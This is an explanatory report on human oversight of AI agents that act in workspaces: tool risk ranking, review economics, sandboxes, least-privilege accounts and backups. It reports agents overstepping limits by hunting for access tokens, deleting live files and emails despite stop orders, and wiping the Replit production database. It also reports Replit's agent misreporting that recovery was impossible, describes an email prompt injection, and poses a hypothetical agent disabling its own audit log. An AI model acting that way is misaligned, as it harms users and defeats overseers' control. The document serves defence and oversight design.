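# Human Oversight and Accountability for AI Agents That Act in Workspaces

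## What changes when an AI system acts instead of answering

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by choosing and using tools. A chatbot writes an answer and stops, whereas an agent may also edit a file, run a program, send an email or change a database record, then look at the outcome and take the next step. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people decide what an agent may do, watch it, stop it and correct its work. The related idea of accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain what an agent did and repair any harm.

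### How an agent acts

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. The harness gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed form, such as the tool "send email" with an address and a message, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. Each use of a tool is called a tool call. The cycle repeats until the task is done or the model outputs a request for human help. The programmer Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

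Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a 2026 post by the company that makes the Claude models, describes an employee asking an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and amount, chooses a category and files the expense in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent might pause and ask whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. Without tools, the same model could read the receipts but couldn't file the expenses.

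The agent's workspace is the files, accounts and services the employee gives it access to. Here that means the photos, the expense system and, if the employee agrees, the shared drive. The workspace matters as much as the model does because, as Anthropic notes, the same agent reaches different data, with different stakes, on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

Every request passes through the harness before anything happens, so a check can always go there. The harness can carry out the request at once, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves it. The check is limited because a single request can be to run a program, which may then do many things that the request does not list.

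### A wrong answer and a wrong action

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still has to act on it before it does damage, and may notice the error or ignore the answer instead. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* treats an agent that may suggest a reply to a customer as a different problem from one that may send it. Even if the two replies are identical, an employee can correct a mistake in the suggested one in a few seconds, whereas the customer may have read the sent one before anyone in the company sees the mistake.

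An agent also takes many steps, most of them trivial, and its closing message only describes them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) write that streams of tiny actions can have severe combined consequences, even though the stakes of each action may be low. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. Declining one meeting hardly matters, but declining the same collaborator for three months might.

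An agent can hand over a correct spreadsheet after deleting the folder that held the source data, and checking the spreadsheet would not reveal the deletion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch such errors. It adds that testing in advance cannot cover them either, because nobody can list every sequence of actions that a system working without step-by-step instructions could take.

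Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often agents take actions that cannot be undone. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls from the interface its customers use to build their own products, and used Claude to classify them. About 0.8% looked irreversible, typically an email to a customer, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. The irreversible share is small, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample. These percentages are rough because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, and some of the actions may have been simulations. They also cover only one company's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026.

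### How a change travels in software

Nearly half of the tool calls in that sample came from software engineering, and much of the vocabulary of agent oversight comes from there too. The terms below follow the glossary of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

Suppose a developer wants to correct the tax rate on an invoice page. The project is stored in a repository, a folder that keeps the history of every file in it. The developer opens a branch, a parallel version of the project, so the main version stays unchanged. Saving a set of changes there creates a commit, which records what changed, when, and under whose name. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add those commits to the main version. Colleagues review the diff, which shows what the change adds and removes, and approve it or request changes. The merge adds the change to the main version, which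 everyone else works from. Deployment puts the new version into use, often first in a staging environment for tests and then in production, the live system that customers rely on.

An agent can take any of these steps if someone gives it the tools. Before the merge, a bad change harms almost nobody because it sits on a branch that others can ignore. After the merge, a team can still revert the change through GitHub, which opens a new pull request that reverses the old one, but this doesn't refund customers who have paid the wrong tax in the meantime.

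Other kinds of work follow looser versions of the same path, such as from draft to shared copy to published page. Email has almost no such path, because the agent writes and sends a message in one tool call unless it saves a draft first.

### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a system that decides which actions Claude Code, the company's programming agent, may take without asking. It lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

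Overeager help is the most common form of overreach. The agent works on the task the user set but goes beyond what the user would have approved. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. Without asking for permission, it searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens, which work much like passwords and may have belonged to a different job. Anthropic's engineers observe that such behaviour is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and looks like ordinary problem-solving.

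Another is the honest mistake, in which the agent is wrong about what its action will affect. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* (September 2026) retells a developer's story from Reddit. The developer had told an agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. While clearing out an old test copy, the agent followed 614 folders that were links to the live files and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. The story rests on the developer's word, and the post is gone. If it is accurate, the agent was following a clear instruction but treated the links as part of the copy.

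In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read, in order to redirect it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches a user's inbox and finds an email telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The attack can work because the model receives both the user's request and the malicious email as text.

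The remaining cause is a goal of the agent's own. A hypothetical example is an agent that is tidying a company's server settings and switches off the log of its own actions so that nobody will notice and correct what it does next. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. In September it assessed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers intended, because the models had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on and had acted recklessly. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The conduct was closer to overeager help than to the pursuit of a private goal, though it was more serious than "overeager" suggests.

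These causes can overlap. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. The engineers classify this as overeagerness, but it could equally be called a mistake. The label makes little difference to stopping the harm because, as they point out, the defence is to block the action whatever the cause. The cause matters later, when someone has to prevent a repeat. A clearer instruction may prevent overreach, but it will not stop an attack through an email that a stranger has planted.

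### Three moments of control

A person can step in before an agent acts, while it is working, or after it finishes but before the result takes effect. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build these systems, describes a pattern for each: approval before the agent executes an action, triggers that halt a running agent when it meets a sign of risk such as sensitive data, and review of the results before the agent commits them or continues.

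Users can control an agent's actions in advance by setting rules, approving a plan, or answering a permission prompt, which pauses the agent until a person allows or denies one action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch errors in the details of later steps. Prompts show those details, but a long task produces so many prompts that people stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. For long chains of actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible to approve every action and recommends human decisions at defined points instead.

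A person can watch an agent while it works and interrupt it, but the evidence on how much people do so is mixed. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never deliberately read the reasoning the agents displayed. The researchers suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and quick. One developer had found that an agent does not get back on track after a correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

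In Anthropic's usage data, people new to Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its stop). Experienced users interrupted it in about 9%, even though they also let it run without approvals far more often. They seem to have replaced approving actions beforehand with interrupting the agent while it works. Still, more than nine in ten of their turns ran without interruption, and we can't tell from this figure whether anyone was watching.

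The 17 developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work after a run. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. The researchers had asked about the time before, during and after a run, so the order of their findings partly reflects their questions.

Reviewing an agent's finished work gives a person control over the result only if the work has not yet taken effect. Baum and colleagues divide an agent's run into specification, action and inspection, and in their account, inspection mainly serves to improve the instructions for the next run. It can't change the current result unless that result is still waiting for release. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks a person only after doing something irreversible. Teams can deliberately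 delay an action to allow for review. GitHub, for instance, lets a team require a person's approval before a deployment to production. When a tool acts immediately, as with an email that goes out at once, a person can intervene only beforehand.

### An example company

This example uses an invented ten-person company that sells invoicing software to small firms. It keeps its code in one shared repository, its customer records in one production database, and its customer correspondence in one mailbox. The company gives an agent more tools in four stages without changing the underlying model.

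An agent's mistake about invoices shows what changes at each stage. A customer complains that the day and month are swapped in the due dates on its invoices. The agent concludes that every customer's dates are swapped, when only this customer's are.

1. The agent can read files and draft text. It writes a note that explains the supposed fault and proposes a fix. A developer who knows the other customers' invoices reads it, sees the error and deletes the note.

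2. The agent can also edit files and make commits on its own branch. It now writes the fix itself. The error sits in the diff for anyone who looks, and the version that the rest of the team uses has not changed.

3. The agent can also run commands and merge pull requests. It runs the company's tests, which pass because none of them covers due dates, and merges the change. The other developers now build on it, and the next deployment carries it to every customer. A revert repairs the code but not the invoices that went out in between.

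4. The agent can also reach the production database and the customer mailbox. It "corrects" the dates on all stored invoices and writes to the customers that the problem is solved. Nobody can unsend those emails, and the right dates survive only if someone kept a backup.

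## Ranking an agent's tools by the harm they could do

The invoicing company's agent made the same mistake at all four stages, and the harm grew only because its tools changed. A company deciding how much control to apply can therefore start by ranking the tools. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) sorts agents similarly. An agent that books irreversible payments with little review belongs in a different risk tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

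The simplest ranking has two classes. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes software that lets a personal agent use its memory and other internal tools freely. By default, the software asks the user about each call to any other tool, including those for the file system. This split is easy to run, but it puts renaming a file in the same class as making a payment.

### Four ratings for each tool

Tool power is the harm a tool could do if an agent used it wrongly. It depends mostly on whether people can undo the effect, how far the effect spreads, what permissions the tool has, and what data it uses.

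| Dimension | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Changes nothing, or one step undoes it | Undoing it takes work or leaves some effects behind | Nobody can undo it |
| Reach | The agent's own branch or folder | Files and services that colleagues share | Customers, other companies or the public |
| Privilege | Reads, or changes only the agent's own files | Changes things that others rely on | Acts with the full rights of an administrator or employee |
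| Data sensitivity | Public, test or ordinary project files | Internal plans and staff matters | Customer records, payment details, passwords |

A tool's privilege is easy to overlook because it depends on the account the tool uses, and the tool's name doesn't show it. Two tools may both "query the database", one with an account that can only read and the other with an account that can delete every table.

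A tool's rank should be its highest rating, because an average can hide the property that makes the tool dangerous. An email tool that handles only public information still can't unsend a message. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) puts a hypothetical tool-using agent in the high-risk tier despite an average score of 2.08, because it scored 3 for the systems it could reach and 3 for the routes by which data could leave. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, applies similar reasoning to software that reads financial documents, where good results elsewhere can't make up for an error in a high-impact field such as the amount.

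The rating also depends on how the agent uses the tool. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts individual calls into tiers by reversibility and reach. Searching a calendar is in the lowest tier, creating an email draft is in the second, and emailing an outsider or moving a meeting in a way that notifies the guests is in the third. One tool can appear in several tiers, since a deletion with a narrow filter affects far fewer records than one with no filter. The harness can apply a different rule to each tier. A tool that can run any command should be rated by the worst thing its account could do, unless the harness restricts it to named commands.

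### Combinations of tools

Rating each tool separately misses some of the danger. An agent that can read customer records but can't send anything can misuse them only inside the workspace. An agent that can send messages but sees no private data can embarrass the company. An agent with both tools can send one customer's invoices to another or, after a prompt injection, to a stranger. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe such actions as "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

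Ten tools make 45 pairs, and few companies will work through them all. A quicker way is to list the tools that bring something in, such as private data or text from outsiders, and the tools that can send something out or change something important. Each pairing across the two lists should have its own rank, based on the worst result the two tools could produce together. Reading files and running commands is one such pair, because an agent that finds a password in a file can use it to run commands with the owner's rights. Controls usually fit better on the tools that send or change things, because agents read constantly and a check on reading would interrupt far more work.

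### When a review pays for itself

A ranking shows where to look first, and a little arithmetic shows whether looking is worth the cost. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the company pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost p × L × (1 − d) on average. Review therefore pays when

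p × L × d > c

The following numbers are invented. An agent edits a file on its own branch, with a 2% chance of an error that would cost $50. A review costs $2, but even a perfect reviewer would save only $1 on average. The same agent then prepares a production migration, a change to the structure or contents of the live database. The chance of an error is only 0.5%, but an error would cost $200,000. A $40 review that catches half of the errors would save $500 on average.

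These estimates can be rough, since the review would still be worthwhile if any one of the migration figures were wrong by a factor of ten. The rule leaves out some things, such as the harm done when a reviewer blocks a correct action, and L has to include harm to customers as well as to the company.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive in *Act or Escalate?* that, if the reviewer is perfect, an agent should hand a decision to a person when the agent's chance of being right falls below 1 − c/L. For the migration, that threshold is 99.98%.

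The rule also treats each action as separate, whereas an unreviewed error can spread into later actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect. Let a be the share of actions that run without review, h the expected harm from one of them (p × L in the terms above), and β the strength with which errors spread. The average cost per action is then

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a(1 + βa)

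If errors don't spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review everything when expected harm h exceeds the review cost c, and nothing when it doesn't. If errors spread, some review is worthwhile even when h is below c. In the paper's example, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should have about a fifth of its actions reviewed. If its expected harm is 80% of the review cost, the share rises to about 92%. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error, so it overstates the benefit of review.

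Approval fatigue also lowers d as the number of reviews grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a drop among paid testers. Suppose the person who checks the migration must also approve 60 branch edits that day. Those reviews cost $120 and save at most $60. If they also lower d for the migration from 0.5 to 0.3, the company loses another $200 of expected savings, leaving it at least $260 worse off than if it had reviewed only the migration.

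*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect with 125 agent actions, most of them hard to judge. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a fixed capacity, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% under the best policy, which sent the reviewer 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, so these figures depend on reviewers tiring in this way. The 64% also doesn't carry over to everyday work, where far fewer actions are doubtful.

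A company with limited attention for oversight should therefore start with the tools at the top of the list and work down. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves a version of this for automated yes-or-no decisions. If people can review only k cases, the policy with the lowest expected loss picks the k cases where review would reduce expected loss the most, and stops early if the reduction reaches zero. Each extra review then reduces expected loss by no more than the one before.

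### The four-stage company, ranked

The ratings for the invoicing company assume that the agent's commands run under a developer's ordinary account with internet access.

| Stage | New tool | Reversibility | Reach | Privilege | Data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read files, draft text | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | Edit and commit on its own branch | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
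| 3 | Merge pull requests | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 3 | Run commands | High | High | High | High | High |
| 4 | Change the production database | High | High | High | High | High |
| 4 | Send from the customer mailbox | High | High | Medium | High | High |

At the first two stages, it is enough to check the finished work, though stage 1 ranks low only if nobody has left a password in the repository. Someone should review a merge before the change spreads, and merging ranks high if every merge goes straight to customers. For high-ranked tools, someone should decide on each consequential action, or the company should withhold the tool.

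The third stage brings the largest increase in potential harm because it lets the agent run commands. Running commands ranks above merging, though merging can look more serious because colleagues notice it. A command could delete files outside the project or upload the whole codebase to a public site. Limiting the agent to the single command that runs its tests removes most of that risk.

Anthropic rates the severity of harm on a single scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, is a 0. Deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and irreversible company-wide harm, such as leaking all of the source code, is a 10. A faulty edit on a branch would score close to 0, and wrongly rewriting every stored invoice would score about 7. The leak possible at stage 3 would score 10, higher than the obvious mistake at stage 4. The published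 examples leave a wide gap between 0 and 7, so they are little help in scoring a faulty merge.

Anthropic had a model score sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so the scale measures what an agent did, while the four ratings estimate what it could do. The graders also scored separately how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Any review of past incidents would benefit from the same separate score, because an agent that deletes production rows on request hasn't overreached, however severe the result.

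### Letting a model do the labelling

Ten people can rate six tools in an afternoon, but a large company may connect its agents to hundreds of tools that change often, and it will want software to label them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well a model can label tools by potential harm, alongside an experiment on how people use permission rules.

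Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Three people labelled 120 of them, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones, using only each tool's name, description and input format. The labels covered the type of action (such as reading, deleting or spending), the sensitivity of the data, and whether the effect reaches other people, money or the physical world. Yan's scheme doesn't rate privilege directly, and a tool's description rarely shows which account the tool runs under.

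A language model then labelled the same tools. Yan refined its instructions on 20 of them and tested it on 100 others. The model's action labels fully matched the people's for 69% of the test tools, or 90% when only the main action had to match. Agreement was 78% on data sensitivity and 87% on outside effects.

Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut the misses only to 11%, because the model made most of its mistakes confidently. When Yan ran ten difficult tools through the model ten times each, five received different action labels across runs. The test included no deliberately misleading descriptions, which an attacker could easily write. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security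 boundary on its own. A model can make a useful first draft of the ranking, and a person should then check every tool it rated harmless.

People also disagree, especially when the question is vague. Yan's labellers agreed closely on what each tool does. In Turan's study, a language model played cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers and judged how risky each action was. The three reviewers agreed only moderately, and the pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, against 45 for the cautious one. The studies used different material and Turan's reviewers were not human, but the contrast suggests that raters should describe what a tool can do before anyone debates whether the risk is acceptable.

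### Whether better models need less control

Models keep improving, and p falls as they do. One could conclude that control should follow a model's record, whatever tools it has, and that yesterday's approvals are a waste of time today. For weak tools, this is right. For the rest, it depends on how low p has to go before a review stops paying, which the rule gives as c / (L × d). With d = 0.5 and invented costs:

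| Action | L | c | Review pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch edit | $50 | $2 | 8% |
| Merge | $5,000 | $30 | 1.2% |
| Production migration | $200,000 | $40 | 0.04% |

Better models make the most difference in the middle of the table. If an agent's faulty merges fall from 2% to 0.5%, the company can reasonably stop reviewing each one. For the migration, p would have to fall from 0.5% to below 0.04%. Confirming that drop would take about 7,500 migrations in a row without an error, by a common statistical rule of thumb, and a ten-person company will never run that many. The rule also applies only to errors that happen by chance, whereas an attacker who plants instructions will aim for the most damaging action.

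There is also evidence that p falls unevenly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of tasks. They measured how consistently the models behaved when repeating a task, how well they coped with faults and rewordings, and how well their stated confidence matched their results. Accuracy rose much faster than these measures of reliability. They left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since the study came out in February 2026, but a higher score on a standard benchmark doesn't show that they have.

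A model's error rate also changes with the software around it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, in settings that tempted them to overreach. One folder held the only copy of the production passwords in a file that looked like rubbish. Across about 7,500 runs, one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went beyond its task in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which of four products it ran in. The product that stopped to ask before continuing had by far the lowest rates. Within one product, the choice of model changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. Because the researchers built the settings as traps, the rates are a poor guide to how often agents overreach in everyday work, but they show that a company can't determine p from the model alone.

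Asking the agent how sure it is isn't a reliable way to estimate p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and found them overconfident in 66% of model-condition combinations. The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual averages were 75% to 80%. After further training, one model applied the cost rule almost perfectly, but only when the researchers supplied the accuracy figure. These were small or older models making yes-or-no predictions, so newer agents may judge themselves better. A company should still take p from its own records of the agent's work.

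Published positions on agent autonomy differ less than the debate suggests. Anthropic has gone furthest in letting agents act on their own, and since August 2026 an automated check has replaced most permission prompts by default for many of its users. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Huang and Zhou hold that an agent's authority to act should determine the kind of control. In their design for a telephone network, the agent repairs low-priority faults by itself and passes urgent ones to a person.

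*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is stricter and allows no unreviewed actions once the expected harm exceeds the review cost. If an agent takes hundreds of such actions a day, this rule is hard to reconcile with Turan's point that reviewers tire. The company would have to add reviewers or have the agent do less.

An average can also mislead when a single loss would ruin the company. A 0.5% chance of losing $200,000 has an expected cost of only $1,000, but the loss might close a ten-person firm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* treats detection and repair as insufficient for harm that is irreversible and larger than an organisation can accept. It requires either a permission that the agent can't hold or a separately authorised route that no agent controls. In the invoicing company, the agent could write the migration and a developer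 could run it from an account that the agent can't use.

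## Limiting what the agent can reach and making its work reversible

If only a developer's account can run a migration, the agent can't run one on the production database, even when nobody is watching. Such protections work as well on the hundredth action as on the first. They prevent a wrong action or limit its damage, whereas a better model or clearer instructions only make the error less likely.

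### Why an instruction is not a boundary

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, used the open-source agent OpenClaw on her email. She ran it on a small computer and messaged it from her phone. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she quotes her instruction to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshots show her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, telling it not to at 6:01, and telling it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without first showing her a plan.

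Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to fit the model's context window. She wrote that her instruction got lost in the summary.

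An instruction is only text in the conversation, so it can drop out, as hers did, or the model can give it too little weight. The same was true of the stop messages. Weeks of good behaviour gave no warning because the failure happened only with an inbox larger than the test one. Yan cites the case as evidence that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that stepping in after the agent has started may be too late.

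Yue had asked only for suggestions, which an agent can make with read-only access to a mailbox. With that access, it could not have deleted anything, even if it had lost every instruction. A reliable way to stop an agent also has to work outside the conversation, for example by ending the program or withdrawing its access to the mail account. Instructions are still worth writing because they take little effort and prevent many errors, but they are a poor choice as the only protection for anything that people can't get back.

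### Accounts and sandbox

The company should begin by giving the agent accounts of its own instead of a developer's login, each with only the rights its work requires, a principle known as least privilege. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, published by a non-profit that gives security advice, points out that a programming agent needs no access to email, payments or administrative tools. For the invoicing company, whose agent also helps with customer mail, the accounts might look like this:

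| System | What the agent's account can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Read everything, add commits to its own branches | Merge, or change the repository's rules |
| Database | Read and change a test copy with invented customers | Reach production |
| Mailbox | Read billing mail, save drafts through a tool that can't send | Send or delete |
| Hosting service | Read logs from the staging environment | Deploy, or delete anything |

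Somebody has to set up these accounts, which takes perhaps a day, and then respond whenever the agent is denied access. The easy response is to widen its rights, and after a few months of this the account may be as powerful as the developer's. Somebody therefore also has to review the account from time to time and take rights away.

An agent's accounts limit what it can do in other systems, while a sandbox, an isolated environment, limits what it can do from the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that restricts both files and network connections. The file limits keep the agent away from files such as login keys elsewhere on the machine. The network limits let it connect only to approved servers, so it can't send private files elsewhere. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both because each limit protects the other.

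By default, commands run by the code editor Zed's agent can't write outside the project's folders, make network requests, or write to the folder that holds the version history. The last restriction protects the record that people would use to undo the agent's work. It is also inconvenient, because every commit writes to that folder and so needs extra permission.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Cursor, which makes a programming agent, found that many ordinary commands for testing or building software need unexpected privileges, so a crude sandbox breaks them. If the sandbox is a separate machine in the cloud, somebody also has to rebuild the developer's whole set-up there. Cursor reports that when a piece is missing, there is often no error message and the agent does slightly worse work.

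Sandboxed agents also interrupt people less. Anthropic counted 84% fewer permission prompts in its internal use, and Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both companies sell these products, and their figures measure interruptions, not how much harm the sandboxes prevented. Sandboxes also need ongoing maintenance. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic revised its designs after failures, some involving network routes it had deliberately left open. The list of approved servers should be short, and someone should review it whenever it grows.

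### Branch, credentials and bans

The agent should work on its own branch, and the server should reject any attempt to change the main version directly. Claude Code's auto mode sets the same limit by default, but a second AI model enforces it and can misjudge a case, whereas a server rule applies the same way every time. The server should also stop the agent from deleting branches that other people made. A person then has to merge the agent's work, and a branch left unmerged too long will conflict with other people's changes. A branch protects only the files in the repository, so a command that the agent runs while working on its branch can still change a database.

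A credential is a password, key or token that proves an account's rights. Production credentials shouldn't stay in the workspace between tasks. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and the one that searched for other tokens after an authentication error. Neither agent could have done this without a token within reach. OWASP recommends credentials that cover only the current task and expire soon afterwards.

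Cloudflare, which runs network and hosting services, keeps credentials out of its sandboxes. A program outside the sandbox adds the credential to each permitted request, so the agent never sees it and can't leak it. Each request still has all the rights the credential grants, so those rights have to be narrow as well.

Without standing credentials, a developer must grant access each time a job needs it, which is annoying during a late-night outage. A long job may also fail halfway because its access has expired. Before an agent starts on a machine, somebody should search the machine for old, forgotten tokens and cancel each one with the service that issued it, since deleting the file leaves any other copy working.

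The agent will never need to do some things, such as delete the production database, erase the history of the main branch or change its own permissions. The company should block these actions in the system that would carry them out. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems for agents and finds 12 that enforce their rules without relying on an AI model's judgement. Michael and Roesner note that such systems need exact rules. An instruction can tell the agent to be careful with customer data, but a rule that blocks an action has to name the database and the operation.

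A ban should also fail closed, meaning the system refuses the action if the check breaks. In the rare cases where the banned action is the right one, a person has to do it by hand from another account, which is tolerable with five bans but probably not with fifty.

### Making actions undoable

An agent must be able to change things to be useful, so some harmful changes will get through. They cost less if people can undo them. In the production migration example from the cost rule, an error costs $200,000. If the company can restore a backup, the error costs only $10,000 in lost work and apologies. The $40 review then saves only $25 on average, so it is no longer worth doing. But if nobody has tested the backup and it has a one in ten chance of failing, the average loss from an error is $29,000. The review then saves about $73 on average, which is more than it costs.

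If a developer commits all their work to version control before the agent starts, people can return to that commit or to any commit the agent makes later. Version control can't restore files that nobody has added to the repository, and it usually can't restore databases either.

Snapshots cover more because they record a whole database, disk or machine at one moment. The database company Neon typically keeps a history of all changes for up to seven days, and can open the database as it stood at any moment in that period without copying all the data. Agents also install programs and edit settings, so a restored database may not match the rest of the machine. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, has released two open-source systems that can restore an agent's whole computing environment. Rolling everything back also discards any good work done and customer orders placed since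 the snapshot, so it is often better to open the old version beside the live one and copy over what is missing.

With delayed deletion, data disappears from view at once, but the system erases it only after a waiting period. This takes some storage, and the company must still erase the data if a customer has a right to its erasure. The waiting period should be longer than a weekend, because a 48-hour window that opens on Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, when the office is empty. The delay usually applies only to deleting a whole database or disk, so it doesn't help if the agent overwrites invoices one by one.

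The company needs backups that the agent can't touch, held under a different account and preferably with a different provider. The more often it makes them, the less work it can lose, and the longer it keeps them, the later it can notice an error and still recover. Railway, which hosts software and databases, offers daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for 27 and monthly ones kept for 89, according to its documentation page *Backups*. With daily backups alone, an error that goes unnoticed for a week is in all of them. Railway also warns there that wiping a volume, the storage that holds a database, deletes all of its backups.

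Somebody should restore a backup a few times a year, compare it with the live data and time the restore. Railway restores a backup only into the project and environment it came from, so a customer who wants to practise somewhere else needs a separate copy. Each rehearsal takes a few hours and should produce a page of instructions that any of the developers could follow in a real emergency.

### Replit, July 2025

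Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days making an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze", during which nothing was supposed to change. The agent still wiped the app's database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

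The agent had direct access to the live data. SaaStr had assumed that the app's development and production versions had separate databases, but they shared one. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* calls the project a demo app, though its data was real.

Lemkin had also written instructions in capitals eleven times. SaaStr links them to the freeze, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes them just after his complaint that the agent had invented 4,000 people. In either case, the instructions failed. Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds. A freeze holds if someone removes the agent's permission to make changes until the freeze ends.

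The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked. At the time, Neon supplied databases to Replit, and its seven-day history probably made the rollback possible. heise online reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr says 100 hours was the time spent building before the deletion. Because the data was recovered, the lasting loss was probably smaller.

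SaaStr calls the false answer a lie but reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the agent may have had no way of knowing what was recoverable. Someone in Lemkin's position should check the provider's list of backups or ask its support staff.

A separate production database would have made the most difference, because the agent would have deleted test data instead. The Stack reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company began to separate the databases within days. Replit now bars the agent from modifying the production database and lets it read only a copy of the data. The agent can still change the structure of the test database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Before that happens, Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

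### PocketOS, April 2026

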